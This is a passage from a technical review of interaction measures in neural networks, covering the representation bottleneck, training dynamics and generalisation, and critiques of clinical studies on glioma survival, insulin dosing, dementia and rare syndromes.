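But two variables can interact strongly in a large context even if their interaction involves no other variables. If a network only multiplies x₁ by x₂, the pair has the same score at every context size. Only the change in score between context sizes, from 3 to 5 in the game, comes from interactions among larger sets of variables.

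### The bottleneck at middling context sizes

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, averaged the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) over pairs and inputs. The curve is U-shaped. Pairs interact strongly when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other variables are present, and weakly when about half are. Their follow-up, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), found the same shape in vision transformers, language transformers and networks for three-dimensional shapes. The U-shape appeared by the tenth round of training and persisted to the end.

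Their explanation concerns the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights. A pair has only one context of size 0 and one of size n − 2, but very many in between. If the gradients from different contexts point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel when averaged. The predicted learning strength is

$$F^{(m)}\propto\frac{n-m-1}{n(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}},$$

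where the first fraction is the weight of I⁽ᵐ⁾ in the network's output.

The proof assumes that these gradients average zero, and its formula also requires them to be uncorrelated between contexts. The second condition fails for the network that multiplies x₁ by x₂, where every context gives the same gradient. The formula also predicts a dip that is far too deep for images. With 200 patches, learning at intermediate context sizes would be more than 10²⁹ times weaker than with no context. Deng and colleagues therefore replace n with a much smaller number, arguing that networks learn redundant features, and the curves then match.

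A more basic problem is that the measurement can produce a U shape by itself. It averages second differences over all contexts of one size before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative ones cancel, and the middle has the most contexts. A table of random outputs would show the same pattern. For 12 variables, the values relative to m = 0 are:

| Other variables present | Contexts per pair | Predicted learning strength | Measured strength for random outputs |
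|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |

Random outputs also produce the U shape, so the shape alone doesn't show that medium-sized contexts are hard for networks. Taking absolute values before averaging over contexts would be a better test, since it gives a flat line for random outputs.

Still, training changes the curve. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports that when 5–50% of the patches were present, interactions were stronger in a vision transformer trained to fill in masked patches than in an untrained one. This may partly be because the trained network had already seen many half-masked images. *MogaNet* (2022) cites the bottleneck as a reason for a new architecture, on the view that medium-sized contexts carry the most useful features for telling classes apart.

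### Training losses that shift the balance

Deng and colleagues also changed the balance directly, by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The term uses a comparison between outputs with a share r₁ and a larger share r₂ of the variables unmasked:

$$\Delta u(r_1,r_2)=\text{average of }v(S_2)-\frac{r_2}{r_1}\,v(S_1),\qquad S_1\subset S_2.$$

If a network only adds up the separate effects of its variables and outputs 0 when everything is masked, doubling the number of unmasked variables doubles the average output, and Δu is zero. With the same zero output, a nonzero Δu comes from interactions. In the three-variable game, Δu is 3 − 2·1 = 1 when going from one variable to two, and 8 − 1.5·3 = 3.5 when going from two to three. An encouraging loss trains the network to classify correctly from Δu alone, while a suppressing loss pushes predictions based on Δu towards equal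 probabilities for all classes. Each loss changed the measured curve mainly in the intended range.

The table shows some of the effects. The test accuracies are from 2021, and the other columns are from 2025. The loss gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

| Contexts favoured in training | Test accuracy (VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet) | Training loss (same task) | Loss gap (same task) | Accuracy under attack (eight-layer network, census data) |
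|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55.6% | 0.226 | 1.75 | 44.7% |
| No preference | 56.2% | 0.006 | 2.98 | 39.3% |
| Middling | 55.8% | – | – | 18.1% |
| Large | 55.4% | 0.011 | 3.35 | 2.0% |

Favouring small contexts narrowed the loss gap in all four image experiments. But test accuracy barely changed in this experiment, and across six combinations of network and dataset the change ranged from a drop of about 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.7. The gap can shrink without better accuracy because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. The training term suppresses large contexts by acting on the output for the unmasked image, so it may narrow the gap partly by making the network less confident.

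Deng and colleagues conclude that networks favouring large contexts fit their training data best. This was true on tabular data, but in the four image experiments these networks had no lower training loss than normal networks, and on Tiny-ImageNet their loss was higher.

The effect on robustness to adversarial inputs is clearer. Networks favouring small contexts were more robust than normal ones in all four tests, by about 3–5 percentage points. Networks favouring large contexts were less robust in all four, though by only about 5 points on the television commercials dataset.

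Favouring large contexts also made image networks more sensitive to layout. Masking random patches reduced their accuracy much more than masking only the edges of the image. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a greater reliance on global structure. However, masking the edges usually leaves the object visible, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

### Two phases of training

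The two-phase account describes interaction size rather than context size. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) extracted AND and OR patterns at successive points in training, usually for ten randomly chosen patches or words. They then added up the strength of the salient patterns of each size.

Before training, most of the interaction strength comes from medium-sized sets of variables, as noise would produce, because ten variables form 252 sets of size five but only ten of size one. In the first phase of training, medium and large interactions fade and small ones grow. In the second phase, larger and larger interactions appear, and the gap between test and training loss widens. This pattern held in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes. Using one validation image from each of 200 classes,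 Zhang, Ren and Lou more recently found the same pattern in a VGG-16 trained for 256 epochs (passes through the training data).

Two details of the method limit what the timing can show. The method normalises the strengths at each point in training, so a decline means a smaller share of the total, not necessarily a weaker effect. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also placed the boundary between the phases at the epoch where the loss gap began to grow, so the boundary and the loss gap match by definition. The near absence of large interactions just before that epoch is still informative.

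Networks probably learn small interactions first because these are more stable when the input is noisy. Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts of Different Complexities*, added random noise to the input. If the noise has a standard deviation of r times the distance between each variable and its baseline, the simplest term in an interaction of size s has a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 + r²)ˢ − 1. With r = 0.5, the variance is 0.25 for one variable, 2.05 for five and 8.3 for ten. In eight trained networks, the variance of the interactions also grew roughly exponentially with size.

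Ren, Zhang and colleagues developed this into a theory of the second phase. They treat training as fitting the finished network's interactions while noise in the weights gradually declines. An interaction of size k has noise with variance 2ᵏσ², which acts as a penalty on large interactions. For a model that fits a single interaction, the best strength under noise is 1/(1 + 4ᵏσ²) of the final strength.

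| Noise σ² | Size 1 | Size 3 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 61% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% | 99% | 91% |

Larger interactions emerge as the noise falls. The full version of the theory matched the measured distributions well, but it takes the finished network's interactions as given and fits σ² separately at each epoch. The theory can explain why large interactions come late, but it can't be used to determine whether they are overfitted, because useful large interactions would also come late.

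### Which interactions generalise

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested whether large interactions carry over to new data by comparing the average interactions in training images with those in test images. The similarity fell steadily as interaction size increased. They also gave 0.17% of the training examples wrong labels, which a network can only memorise. The networks used much larger interactions for these examples than for correctly labelled ones.

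He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced a test of whether an individual interaction generalises. They train a second network on the test data and count an interaction as generalisable if it is salient in both networks with the same sign. Zhang, Ren and Lou applied this test to two VGG-16 networks, each trained on a different half of the Tiny-ImageNet training set. Over 70% of the effect of single variables generalised, compared with 32.75% for interactions of size six. Positive effects generalised more than negative ones (42.7% against 31.6%). These percentages are shares of total strength, not of the number of interactions. After eight epochs, most of the strength was in interactions of sizes one and two.

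The contrast between sizes is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. Suppose each network has eight salient single variables out of ten, all positive, and eight salient AND patterns of size six out of 210, with random signs. By chance, 80% of the single variables would match but only about 2% of the larger patterns. With these invented numbers, 33% agreement at size six would be well above chance, while 70% at size one would be slightly below it.

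The two networks may also differ for reasons unrelated to their data. They can start from different random weights, and the split into AND and OR patterns is not unique, as the BERT experiments showed. One control would be to train two networks on the *same* half of the data. If these also had only a third of the effect in common at size six, the low overlap would reflect instability rather than overfitting.

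Zhang, Ren and Lou report some evidence of transfer that is easier to compare with chance. A list of the 100 most frequent patterns covered 83.0% of an image's salient patterns for photographs of people wearing glasses, divided into nine parts of the face, and 68.7% for motorbikes, also divided into nine parts. A random list would cover about 10%. Pairs of different language models also shared many patterns when they predicted the same next word, especially patterns of one or two words.

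### Does interaction size cause overfitting?

He and colleagues call the learning of non-generalisable interactions the "direct cause" of the loss gap. Their evidence is that the two rise together during training, which doesn't establish causation. If the output is a sum of interactions, a network that does worse on new data must have some interactions that don't generalise, so the claim restates overfitting more than it explains it. Zhang, Ren and Lou more cautiously describe a "strong association" between overfitting and the learning of medium and large interactions.

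In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added noise to a trained network's weights or made small adversarial changes to its inputs. The interactions this created were mostly of medium size, like those that emerge late in training. This shows that disturbing a network produces such interactions, but not that they cause overfitting. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory describes a general trend and can't determine whether any particular interaction generalises.

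The experiments with training losses come closest to a causal test, since changing the balance of contexts changed the loss gap. But they controlled context size, not interaction size, and suppressing strong effects in large contexts can weaken an ordinary two-variable interaction too. The experiments may also have changed the network's confidence.

Some tasks require large interactions. The parity task described earlier depends on all ten digits at once, and a network that learned the rule would generalise perfectly. Learning late in training also isn't always overfitting. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a network learning modular arithmetic from examples in a fixed order reached 90% training accuracy by about epoch 140, but its test accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200 and then rose to 99.5% by epoch 487. Stopping training when the gap between training and test accuracy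 opened would have prevented the network from learning the task.

Large interactions usually accompany overfitting, most plausibly because memorising an example requires details that distinguish it from others, and a combination of many variables provides them. If so, the size of an interaction indicates how specific a pattern is, and whether a specific pattern generalises depends on the task.

### Interaction size as a warning sign

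In a short talk, *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, Deng said that interactions can help debug and improve networks. But they have little advantage over the loss on held-out data for deciding when to stop training. Extracting the patterns for 200 images with ten variables each takes about 200,000 network calls, enough to compute the ordinary loss on 200,000 test images. The published curves also don't show that interactions give an earlier warning, because the boundary between the two phases was set from the loss gap.

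A warning about individual predictions could be more useful, because held-out loss is only an average. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest distrusting even a confident prediction if it relies on many large interactions, or on positive and negative ones that nearly cancel. This check works on new inputs whose correct answer is unknown, because the analyst can explain the score of the predicted class.

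One could test this by taking several thousand unseen inputs, grouping them by the network's confidence, and checking within each group whether predictions with more strength in large interactions are wrong more often. Grouping by confidence matters because confidence already predicts errors and requires no extra computation. The cut-off for "large" would have to be set separately for each network and masking scheme, because the baseline affects how many variables a measured interaction involves.

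## Clinical studies that measured interactions

Researchers have measured interactions in medical networks for two main purposes. Some want to know whether a network that receives several types of data uses interactions between them or only adds up what each type contributes, as in a 2026 study of brain cancer. Others want to show doctors why a network made a recommendation, as in a 2026 study of insulin dosing.

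### Slide images and gene activity in glioma

Networks often predict how long people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, will live more accurately when they receive both a microscope image of the tumour and measurements of its gene activity. A common explanation is that the network learns interactions between the two. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, tested this explanation using data from 575 patients, 195 of whom had died by the end of follow-up.

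Swift and colleagues used only two input variables, one for slide images and one for gene activity. One network condenses each slide image into 2,048 numbers, and another condenses the activity of 12,778 genes into 2,048 numbers. They compared four networks that combine the two lists. They used the log-risk as the output so that the exponential in the Cox model could not create interactions, and they replaced a masked data type with its average over the dataset. Measuring the interaction takes only four network calls per patient.

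Their measure, InterSHAP, comes from *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024). It is the strength of the interactions as a percentage of the strength of all effects. The table also gives the C-index, the probability that a network correctly predicts which of two patients survives longer (0.5 is guessing).

| Network | How it combines the two data types | C-index | Interaction share |
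|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | joins the lists and passes them through ordinary layers | 0.636 | 4.82% |
| Cross-attention | uses each data type to select information from the other | 0.814 | 3.03% |
| Bilinear | multiplies them | 0.819 | 3.72% |
| Gated | weights them differently for each patient | 0.807 | 4.45% |

The slide images made up 37–44% of the contributions and gene activity 52–60%. The better networks showed no more interaction than the weakest one, which suggests that they improved by extracting more from each data type.

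Swift and colleagues also describe an inverse relationship between performance and interaction. With four networks, a rank correlation as strong as theirs (−0.80), positive or negative, would arise by chance a third of the time. The relationship also depends heavily on the early-fusion network, whose C-index rose to 0.71 in a more careful validation. In a separate ten-fold check, this network's interaction share was 1.05% instead of 4.82%. The article does not explain this gap, which is larger than any difference between the four networks.

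### An interaction counted twice

The article illustrates its formulas with an invented patient. The log-risk is 0 with both data types masked, 0.4 with only the slide image, 0.6 with only the gene activity (RNA), and 1.05 with both. The second difference is therefore 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.05.

Swift and colleagues take half of this, 0.025, as the interaction. They give the slide image a Shapley value of 0.425 and RNA a value of 0.6, and note that the three numbers add up to 1.05. But RNA's Shapley value should be 0.625, the average of the 0.6 it adds if it comes first and the 1.05 − 0.4 = 0.65 it adds if it comes second. The two Shapley values then add up to 1.05 on their own, because each includes half of the interaction, so adding another 0.025 would count half of the interaction twice.

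Wenderoth and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the interaction from the Shapley values first. They also count both halves of the interaction.

| Calculation | Slide image | RNA | Interaction | Total | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.425 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 1.05 | 2.4% |
| Same formulas, with the RNA value corrected | 0.425 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 1.075 | 2.3% |
| Original InterSHAP | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 4.8% |

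The printed formulas thus roughly halve a small interaction. If they produced the published results, the range of 3.0–4.8% would correspond to about 6–10% under the original definition. The error is larger for strong interactions. If the output changes only when both data types are present, the interaction's share should be 100%, but the printed formulas give 33%.

It is unclear whether the published percentages contain this error. Swift and colleagues report an interaction share of 99.7% on synthetic XOR data. The printed formulas should give about a third when average values are the stand-in, so the software may use the original definition. Either way, the networks are mostly additive, since even 10% is a small share. The uncertainty matters more for comparisons with other studies.

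A second difference from the original measure affects such comparisons. Wenderoth and colleagues average each interaction over all patients before taking its absolute value, whereas Swift and colleagues take absolute values first. If the interaction were +0.5 in half of the patients and −0.5 in the other half, the original measure would be zero.

### How a network that multiplies can look additive

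For the cross-attention network, the interaction share was 3.03% when average values replaced the masked inputs, 3.51% with values from randomly chosen patients, and 12.13% with zeros. The masking scheme made a much bigger difference than the choice of network. Swift and colleagues attribute the high figure to inputs unlike anything in the training data, and warn that masking may also have inflated interactions in other studies.

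Arithmetic may account for part of it. Suppose a network multiplies two numbers that both average 10, and both are 11 for one patient. If averages are used as the stand-in values, the output is 100 with both numbers replaced, 110 with only one replaced, and 121 with neither replaced. Each variable has a separate effect of 10 and the interaction is 1, which is 4.8% of the total change of 21. If zeros are used instead, the output is 0 unless both numbers are kept, so the interaction is 100% of the change.

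This also helps explain the bilinear network's low share, which Swift and colleagues find striking because that network has to multiply its inputs. A low share under average-value masking means that a patient's departures from the average have roughly additive effects. That is useful when comparing patients, but it doesn't show that the network avoids multiplication.

The result also applies only to interactions between the two condensed lists. It doesn't show how genes combine within the RNA variable, and Swift and colleagues acknowledge that other interactions may occur inside the networks that condense the data. Their attempts to measure interactions in finer detail failed because scoring individual image patches would have taken more than 50,000 network calls per patient, and scores for sets of genes changed when they retrained the network.

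In an exploratory analysis, patients with above-median interaction shares lived for a median of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 months for the others (hazard ratio 1.96). Swift and colleagues caution against treating the share as a new risk factor. The share is computed from the output of a network trained to predict survival, so some correlation with survival is expected. Patients with high shares were also older and more often had glioblastoma, the most aggressive type. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 1.76–2.18, looks too narrow. With 195 deaths, it should run from about 1.5 to 2.6, so the analysis may have counted patients more than once, for example once per network.

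### Does the interaction improve predictions?

An interaction can be large without making a network more accurate. Wenderoth and colleagues measured the size of interactions and their effect on accuracy in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The two data types were hourly measurements over a day and five fixed facts such as age. Interactions made up 11.0% and 12.3% of the contributions in two networks that predicted mortality, and 1.2% and 6.8% in two that predicted a diagnosis code. The researchers also used EMAP, which replaces a network's predictions with the closest additive ones, and found that interactions improved the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by at most 1.2 percentage points.

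They also trained networks to identify types of blood-forming cell from RNA and protein measurements. Interactions made up 0.4–1.9% overall, but they dominated the predictions for B-cell precursors, a rare type that made up 97 of the 7,132 cells. On average, the network's probability for this type rose from 0.007 with all inputs masked to 0.53, and the interaction accounted for 0.45 of the rise.

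Wenderoth and colleagues suggest that combining the data types matters more for rare cells. The output scale could also explain this result, because they measured interactions in probability. Suppose the log-odds start at −5, a probability of 0.007, and each data type adds 2.5. The probability is then 0.076 with one data type and 0.5 with both, so the interaction is 0.5 − 0.076 − 0.076 + 0.007 = 0.355. That is 72% of the rise from 0.007 to 0.5, even though the two effects only add in log-odds. Repeating the analysis in log-odds would show how much of the cell result is due to the scale.

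Training can also change the interaction share. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a training objective that rewards synergy. This raised the share on MIMIC data from 1.34% to 2.54%, though a higher share is useful only if predictions also improve.

Yu, Rosbergen and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging-genetics-based dementia risk prediction using deep survival neural networks*, trained a network on brain scans, age and genetic data from 3,521 people in Rotterdam. The network's strongest interactions were between image features and age, between two image features, and between image features and a genetic feature. Its C-index was 0.88, while a Cox model, which adds effects in log-hazard, reached 0.89 using standard measurements from the scans. A neural network given the same measurements also did no better than the Cox model. The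 interactions may be real, but they did not give the networks an advantage over the Cox model.

### Explaining insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The data covered 1,275 inpatients from one hospital in Shanghai and 292 from two others. The network's average error was 1.00 units of insulin in the first group and 1.12 in the second.

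The explanation for each dose lists the ten most influential items, such as yesterday's glucose reading or a pair of facts that act together. Estimating these scores takes three steps:

1. Replace some of the patient's data with other values, run the network, and repeat this many times.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the dose by adding a coefficient for each variable left in place and for each pair of such variables.
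3. Penalise coefficients that conflict with medical knowledge.

In symbols, the regression looks for the coefficients α that minimise

$$\sum_m w_m\bigl(\langle\alpha,x_m\rangle-y_m\bigr)^2+\sum_k\lambda_k\,C_k(\alpha).$$

Here x_m records which variables and pairs are in place in masked input m, y_m is the network's dose for that input, and w_m is a weight. C_k measures how far the coefficients violate medical rule k, and λ_k sets the strength of the penalty. (The article omits the square, presumably by mistake.)

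He and colleagues call the result the Shapley–Taylor index, but they print the formula for the Shapley interaction index. With three variables, a pair's interaction is measured in two contexts, one with the third variable masked and one with it unmasked. The printed formula weights them equally, while the formula in Dhamdhere and colleagues gives 2/3 to the masked context and 1/3 to the unmasked one. The mix-up matters because He and colleagues chose Shapley–Taylor for its efficiency property, which the Shapley interaction index lacks.

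The regression's weights w_m are those of a third index, Faith-Shap, so without the penalties and with enough samples, it should give approximately Faith-Shap scores. A single Faith-Shap score can have a misleading sign, as in the three-variable game, and the doctors judged the direction of each item separately. So some of the directions they considered unreasonable may come from the index and not from the network.

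### Explanations that have to agree with medicine

A panel of three specialists reviewed the explanations over several rounds, and the engineers turned the panel's feedback into five kinds of penalties. These concern changes in blood glucose, other diabetes medicines, which glucose readings should matter, missing data, and interactions between glucose and insulin.

In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the glucose level after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. Medically, this is a reason to give more insulin. The original explanation gave this pair of inputs a negative effect on the dose, and the constrained explanation gave it a positive effect. Both explanations were for the same network and the same recommended dose.

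A penalty that rules out negative interactions can distort an explanation, as an invented example shows. Suppose the network raises the dose by 1 unit for the insulin cut alone, by 2 for the glucose rise alone, and by 2 for both together. The interaction is then −1. If the penalty applies and the scores must still add up to 2, the best fit is 0.5 for the cut, 1.5 for the rise and 0 for the pair. This explanation understates both separate effects and doesn't show that the network treats the two signals as redundant.

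Constraints can also be harmless. With many coefficients and limited samples, several sets of scores may fit the network almost equally well, in which case choosing the most plausible set barely worsens the fit. The constrained scores still describe the network if R² on unseen masked inputs barely changes when the constraints are added, but if R² falls, they describe what doctors think the network should do. The article reports agreement with medical knowledge, but not R² with and without the constraints.

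This distinction matters for safety because an explanation with a medically wrong sign may accurately reflect something wrong that the network has learned. Constraining the explanation would hide that error without correcting the dose. The penalty on missing data carries the same risk, since a network can learn to rely on whether a test was done. Training the network itself to follow the medical rules would avoid the problem, because the doses would change along with the explanations.

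### Ratings and a test with eight clinicians

Three endocrinologists compared the original and constrained explanations for 40 cases without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Original | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' most influential factors that appear among the top ten items | 58.6% | 80.6% |
| Items with a relevant factor | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| Items that also have the right direction | 63.3% | 79.8% |
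| Items that also have the right size (fully correct) | 52.5% | 74.3% |

About a quarter of the items were still not fully correct. The improvement is largely expected, because the penalties encode the kind of knowledge the raters used to judge the items. Specialists found the explanations more acceptable, but their ratings don't show whether the explanations became more faithful to the network.

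He and colleagues then tested whether the explanations help doctors. Eight clinicians, four junior and four more senior, chose doses for 40 cases. They chose first without AI, then with the network's dose, and finally with the dose and the explanation, with at least a week between rounds. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
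| Average dose error (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence (1–10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The AI dose reduced the dose error by 0.13 units, and the explanation reduced it by a further 0.12. The total improvement was statistically significant, but neither step was significant on its own. He and colleagues say the AI dose contributed little while reasonable explanations significantly improved accuracy, but the data don't support that contrast.

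Every clinician also saw the same cases three times, with the rounds in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A control group that worked through the cases three times without AI would have shown how much. The study had no round with single-variable explanations, so it doesn't show whether the interaction scores helped.

Confidence rose among both junior and senior clinicians, but accuracy improved mainly among the junior clinicians.

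In a further test with ten cases, He and colleagues kept the network's dose but, without telling the clinicians, shuffled the explanation so that factors appeared with the wrong effects. On a score that combined accuracy and confidence, the benefit shrank or turned into harm, especially for the junior clinicians. The content of an explanation therefore affects the people who read it.

This test paired the network's usual dose with a bad explanation. A wrong dose paired with an explanation constrained to look medically sensible may be more dangerous. A future study could give clinicians cases where the network is known to be wrong and compare how often they catch the error with constrained and unconstrained explanations.

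### Race, age and dementia

Shao, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Clinical Data Analysis by Explaining Interaction Effects between Covariates*, designed a score for readers who already know logistic regression. For each patient, they compute the second difference in log-odds for two variables, with all other variables at that patient's own values. They then divide it by the product of the two variables' distances from their baseline values:

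$$\frac{\Delta_{jk}}{(x_j-b_j)(x_k-b_k)}.$$

If the network contains the term d·xⱼxₖ, the score is d, the same as the interaction coefficient in a logistic regression. For a pure product like this, the division also removes the dependence on the baseline. The average excludes patients at the baseline for either variable instead of counting them as zero, which avoids a common problem with yes/no variables.

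On simulated data with 20 true interactions, the score had the right sign for every pair. But about half of the pairs, those with weaker interactions, had scores near zero. The network had not learned these interactions well, so no method that explains the network could have recovered them.

Shao and colleagues then trained a network on 500,000 US veterans aged 65 or older to predict who would develop dementia within ten years. It used 29 variables and had an AUC of 0.740. Of 395 pairs of variables, they list those that involve race. The largest scores among these were +0.69 for race and age and −0.53 for race and body-mass index. In the network's predictions, the risk of dementia rose faster with age in Black veterans than in white veterans.

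The ranking depends partly on units. Age is scaled from 0 to 1 over its whole range, so the score of 0.69 compares the oldest patients with the youngest. If the effect is even across that range, a fifth of the range corresponds to about 0.14, close to the 0.15 for race and chronic kidney disease.

Shao and colleagues found earlier studies that support the direction of both interactions. They acknowledge that a retrained network could give different scores, and they report no confidence intervals. A second method, which fits a simpler model to the network's outputs, gave +0.41 and −0.68, so the signs agree but the two methods differ on which interaction is stronger. The data also exclude people who died within ten years without a dementia diagnosis. If survival differs by both race and age, this exclusion could create part of the interaction between them.

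### Faces and rare diseases

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, studied a network that identifies rare genetic syndromes from a face photograph and a question about the diagnosis. The network was right in 63% of cases. They measured interactions between patches of the photograph and words of the question, then computed a synergy ratio for each patient, which is the share of the total interaction strength that is positive.

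| Syndrome | How distinctive the face is | Patients | Average synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelia de Lange | highly | 447 | 0.613 |
| Noonan | moderately | 207 | 0.591 |
| Angelman | less | 160 | 0.543 |

Wang and Wang conclude that image and text interact more helpfully when the face is more distinctive. The evidence is weak, because three syndromes would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six. Purely random scores would give a ratio near 0.5, and the average over 500 random cases from the whole database was 0.517. Masked patches were black, which can itself create interactions. The text is only a question, so these interactions don't show how the network would combine a face with a patient's symptoms.

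It is also unclear which index this paper estimates. The paper defines its scores with the Shapley interaction index, but its algorithm draws sets of variables uniformly at random and averages the results with equal weights, which estimates the Banzhaf index. Elsewhere the paper describes the sampling as balanced across set sizes, which would bring the estimate closer to the Shapley index.

Wang and Wang use the method to examine the network's diagnoses of two patients with Cornelia de Lange syndrome. The network diagnosed the first patient correctly, with a ratio of 0.54, and positive interactions appeared around the eyes and upper lip, where doctors look for signs of the syndrome. It misdiagnosed the second patient with Robinow syndrome, and the ratio was 0.46. Wang and Wang attribute the error to negative interactions around the eyes and mouth. In their tests on everyday photographs, however,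 one wrong answer had a ratio of 0.62 and one correct answer had 0.41, so the ratio does not reliably indicate whether an answer is correct.

The interpretation of the misdiagnosis also depends on which output Wang and Wang explained. The paper describes it as the score for the predicted syndrome in one place and for the true syndrome in another. If it was the score for the true syndrome, the negative interactions worked against the right diagnosis, as Wang and Wang believe, but if it was the score for Robinow syndrome, the predicted one, they worked against the misdiagnosis.

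## What stands in the way of clinical use

If a hospital wants to show its doctors which combinations of measurements drive a network's risk scores, its first difficulties will be with the patient records, before it computes any interactions.

### Measurements that depend on each other

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators*, trained a random forest on 12 routine measurements to recognise children with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The inputs include the white-cell count and the count of neutrophils, a type of white cell. A child might have 15 billion white cells per litre of blood, 12 billion of them neutrophils. If we mask the white-cell count with a value drawn at random from another child, say 7 billion, the input describes an impossible case, a child with more neutrophils than white cells.

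Another input, the inflammation index SIRI, is the neutrophil count times the monocyte count, divided by the lymphocyte count. A model that summed SIRI and its other inputs would show no interactions among the 12 variables, even though its output would depend on a product of cell counts.

The simplest remedy is to mask measurements together if a formula or definition links them. Merging the white-cell count, neutrophils and SIRI leaves ten variables and 45 pairs instead of 66 but, as with any merging, it hides the interactions among the three.

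### Tests that nobody ordered

Masking is meant to hide a value that exists, but many values in hospital records are missing because nobody did the test, often because the patient did not seem ill enough to need it. A network can learn from which values are missing.

For example, suppose the records show a zero for any test that was not done, and the analyst also uses zero as the baseline value. Suppose also that the network ignores the results of two blood tests but adds 1 to the risk score if a doctor ordered at least one of them. For a patient who had both, the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The network is using the doctor's suspicion, as reflected in the decision to order a test, but the negative value makes the two results appear redundant.

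Filling in missing measurements with typical values can hide interactions. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, merged clinical records with a telephone survey that included no blood tests. About 72% of the merged records therefore received the median for glucose and for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. If an analyst also uses the median as the baseline, glucose shows no interactions in those records. An interaction of 1 in every patient with a real measurement would then average 0.28 over the whole dataset.

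They estimate that filling in these values lowered the AUC by 0.13, because a model trained on the complete records reached 0.978 and the merged model 0.848. But the two figures describe different groups of patients. Using the first model for patients with complete tests raised the overall AUC only from 0.8481 to 0.8496, so most of the gap probably has another cause.

Li and colleagues had far fewer missing values, about 2–3% of the total, although magnesium was missing for 31% of the children from the second hospital. They estimated the missing values from the recorded ones, which assumes that the recorded data explain why a value is missing. That assumption fails if a doctor orders a test because a child looks unwell in a way that nobody writes down. Their method produced five completed versions of each dataset, but they used only the first. Recomputing the interactions on the other four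 would reveal any that depend on the estimated values.

A better solution for a new network is to add a separate yes/no input for each test that records whether it was done. The analyst can then keep that input unchanged and mask a result with values from other patients who had the test. In the example with two blood tests, the interaction between the results drops to zero, and the effect moves to the inputs that record the doctor's orders. Interactions among those inputs may not hold at a hospital where doctors order tests differently.

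### Too few patients for the pairs

Xu, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Biomechanical and movement-quality predictors of lower-limb load-related injury in collegiate athletes*, followed 161 athletes for a season, during which 37 were injured. Their 23 candidate variables form 253 pairs, or nearly seven pairs per injury.

Measuring even one interaction takes many patients. If two yes/no variables divide the patients into four equal groups, the random error of the interaction is twice that of a separate effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many patients. If the interaction is also half as large as the separate effect, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many. In practice the groups are rarely equal. Li and colleagues had 113 children with sepsis in their training data, and two unrelated findings that each occur in 20% of such children would occur together in only four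 or five of them.

Xu and colleagues report one interaction, between uneven impact on the two shins and a poor score on a lunge test. It passed a stability check that they had specified in advance, but they ran the check on resampled groups of the same athletes and had no second group to test.

Searching through all pairs of input variables takes about as much data as the cholesterol study had. An average-sized hospital would do better to choose a few pairs in advance, on clinical grounds, and test them on another hospital's patients.

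### Four hundred and thirty-five pairs

Thirty input variables form 435 pairs. At five seconds per pair, a doctor would need about 36 minutes to read the scores for one patient. Li and colleagues plotted five of their 66 pairs in detail, and the insulin study showed doctors the ten most influential items.

Ranking pairs of variables by their interaction scores always produces a top ten, even if no variables interact. If the scores for 435 pairs are only random error, the largest will typically be about three standard deviations from zero. A pair should therefore be listed only if it passes a test against chance.

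Evidence on how much explanation clinicians can use comes mainly from studies of heatmaps, text and single-variable scores. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In a breast-cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy. In another study, 27 ophthalmologists often understood the explanations less well than they thought, so asking doctors whether a plot is clear is a poor test of whether they can read it.

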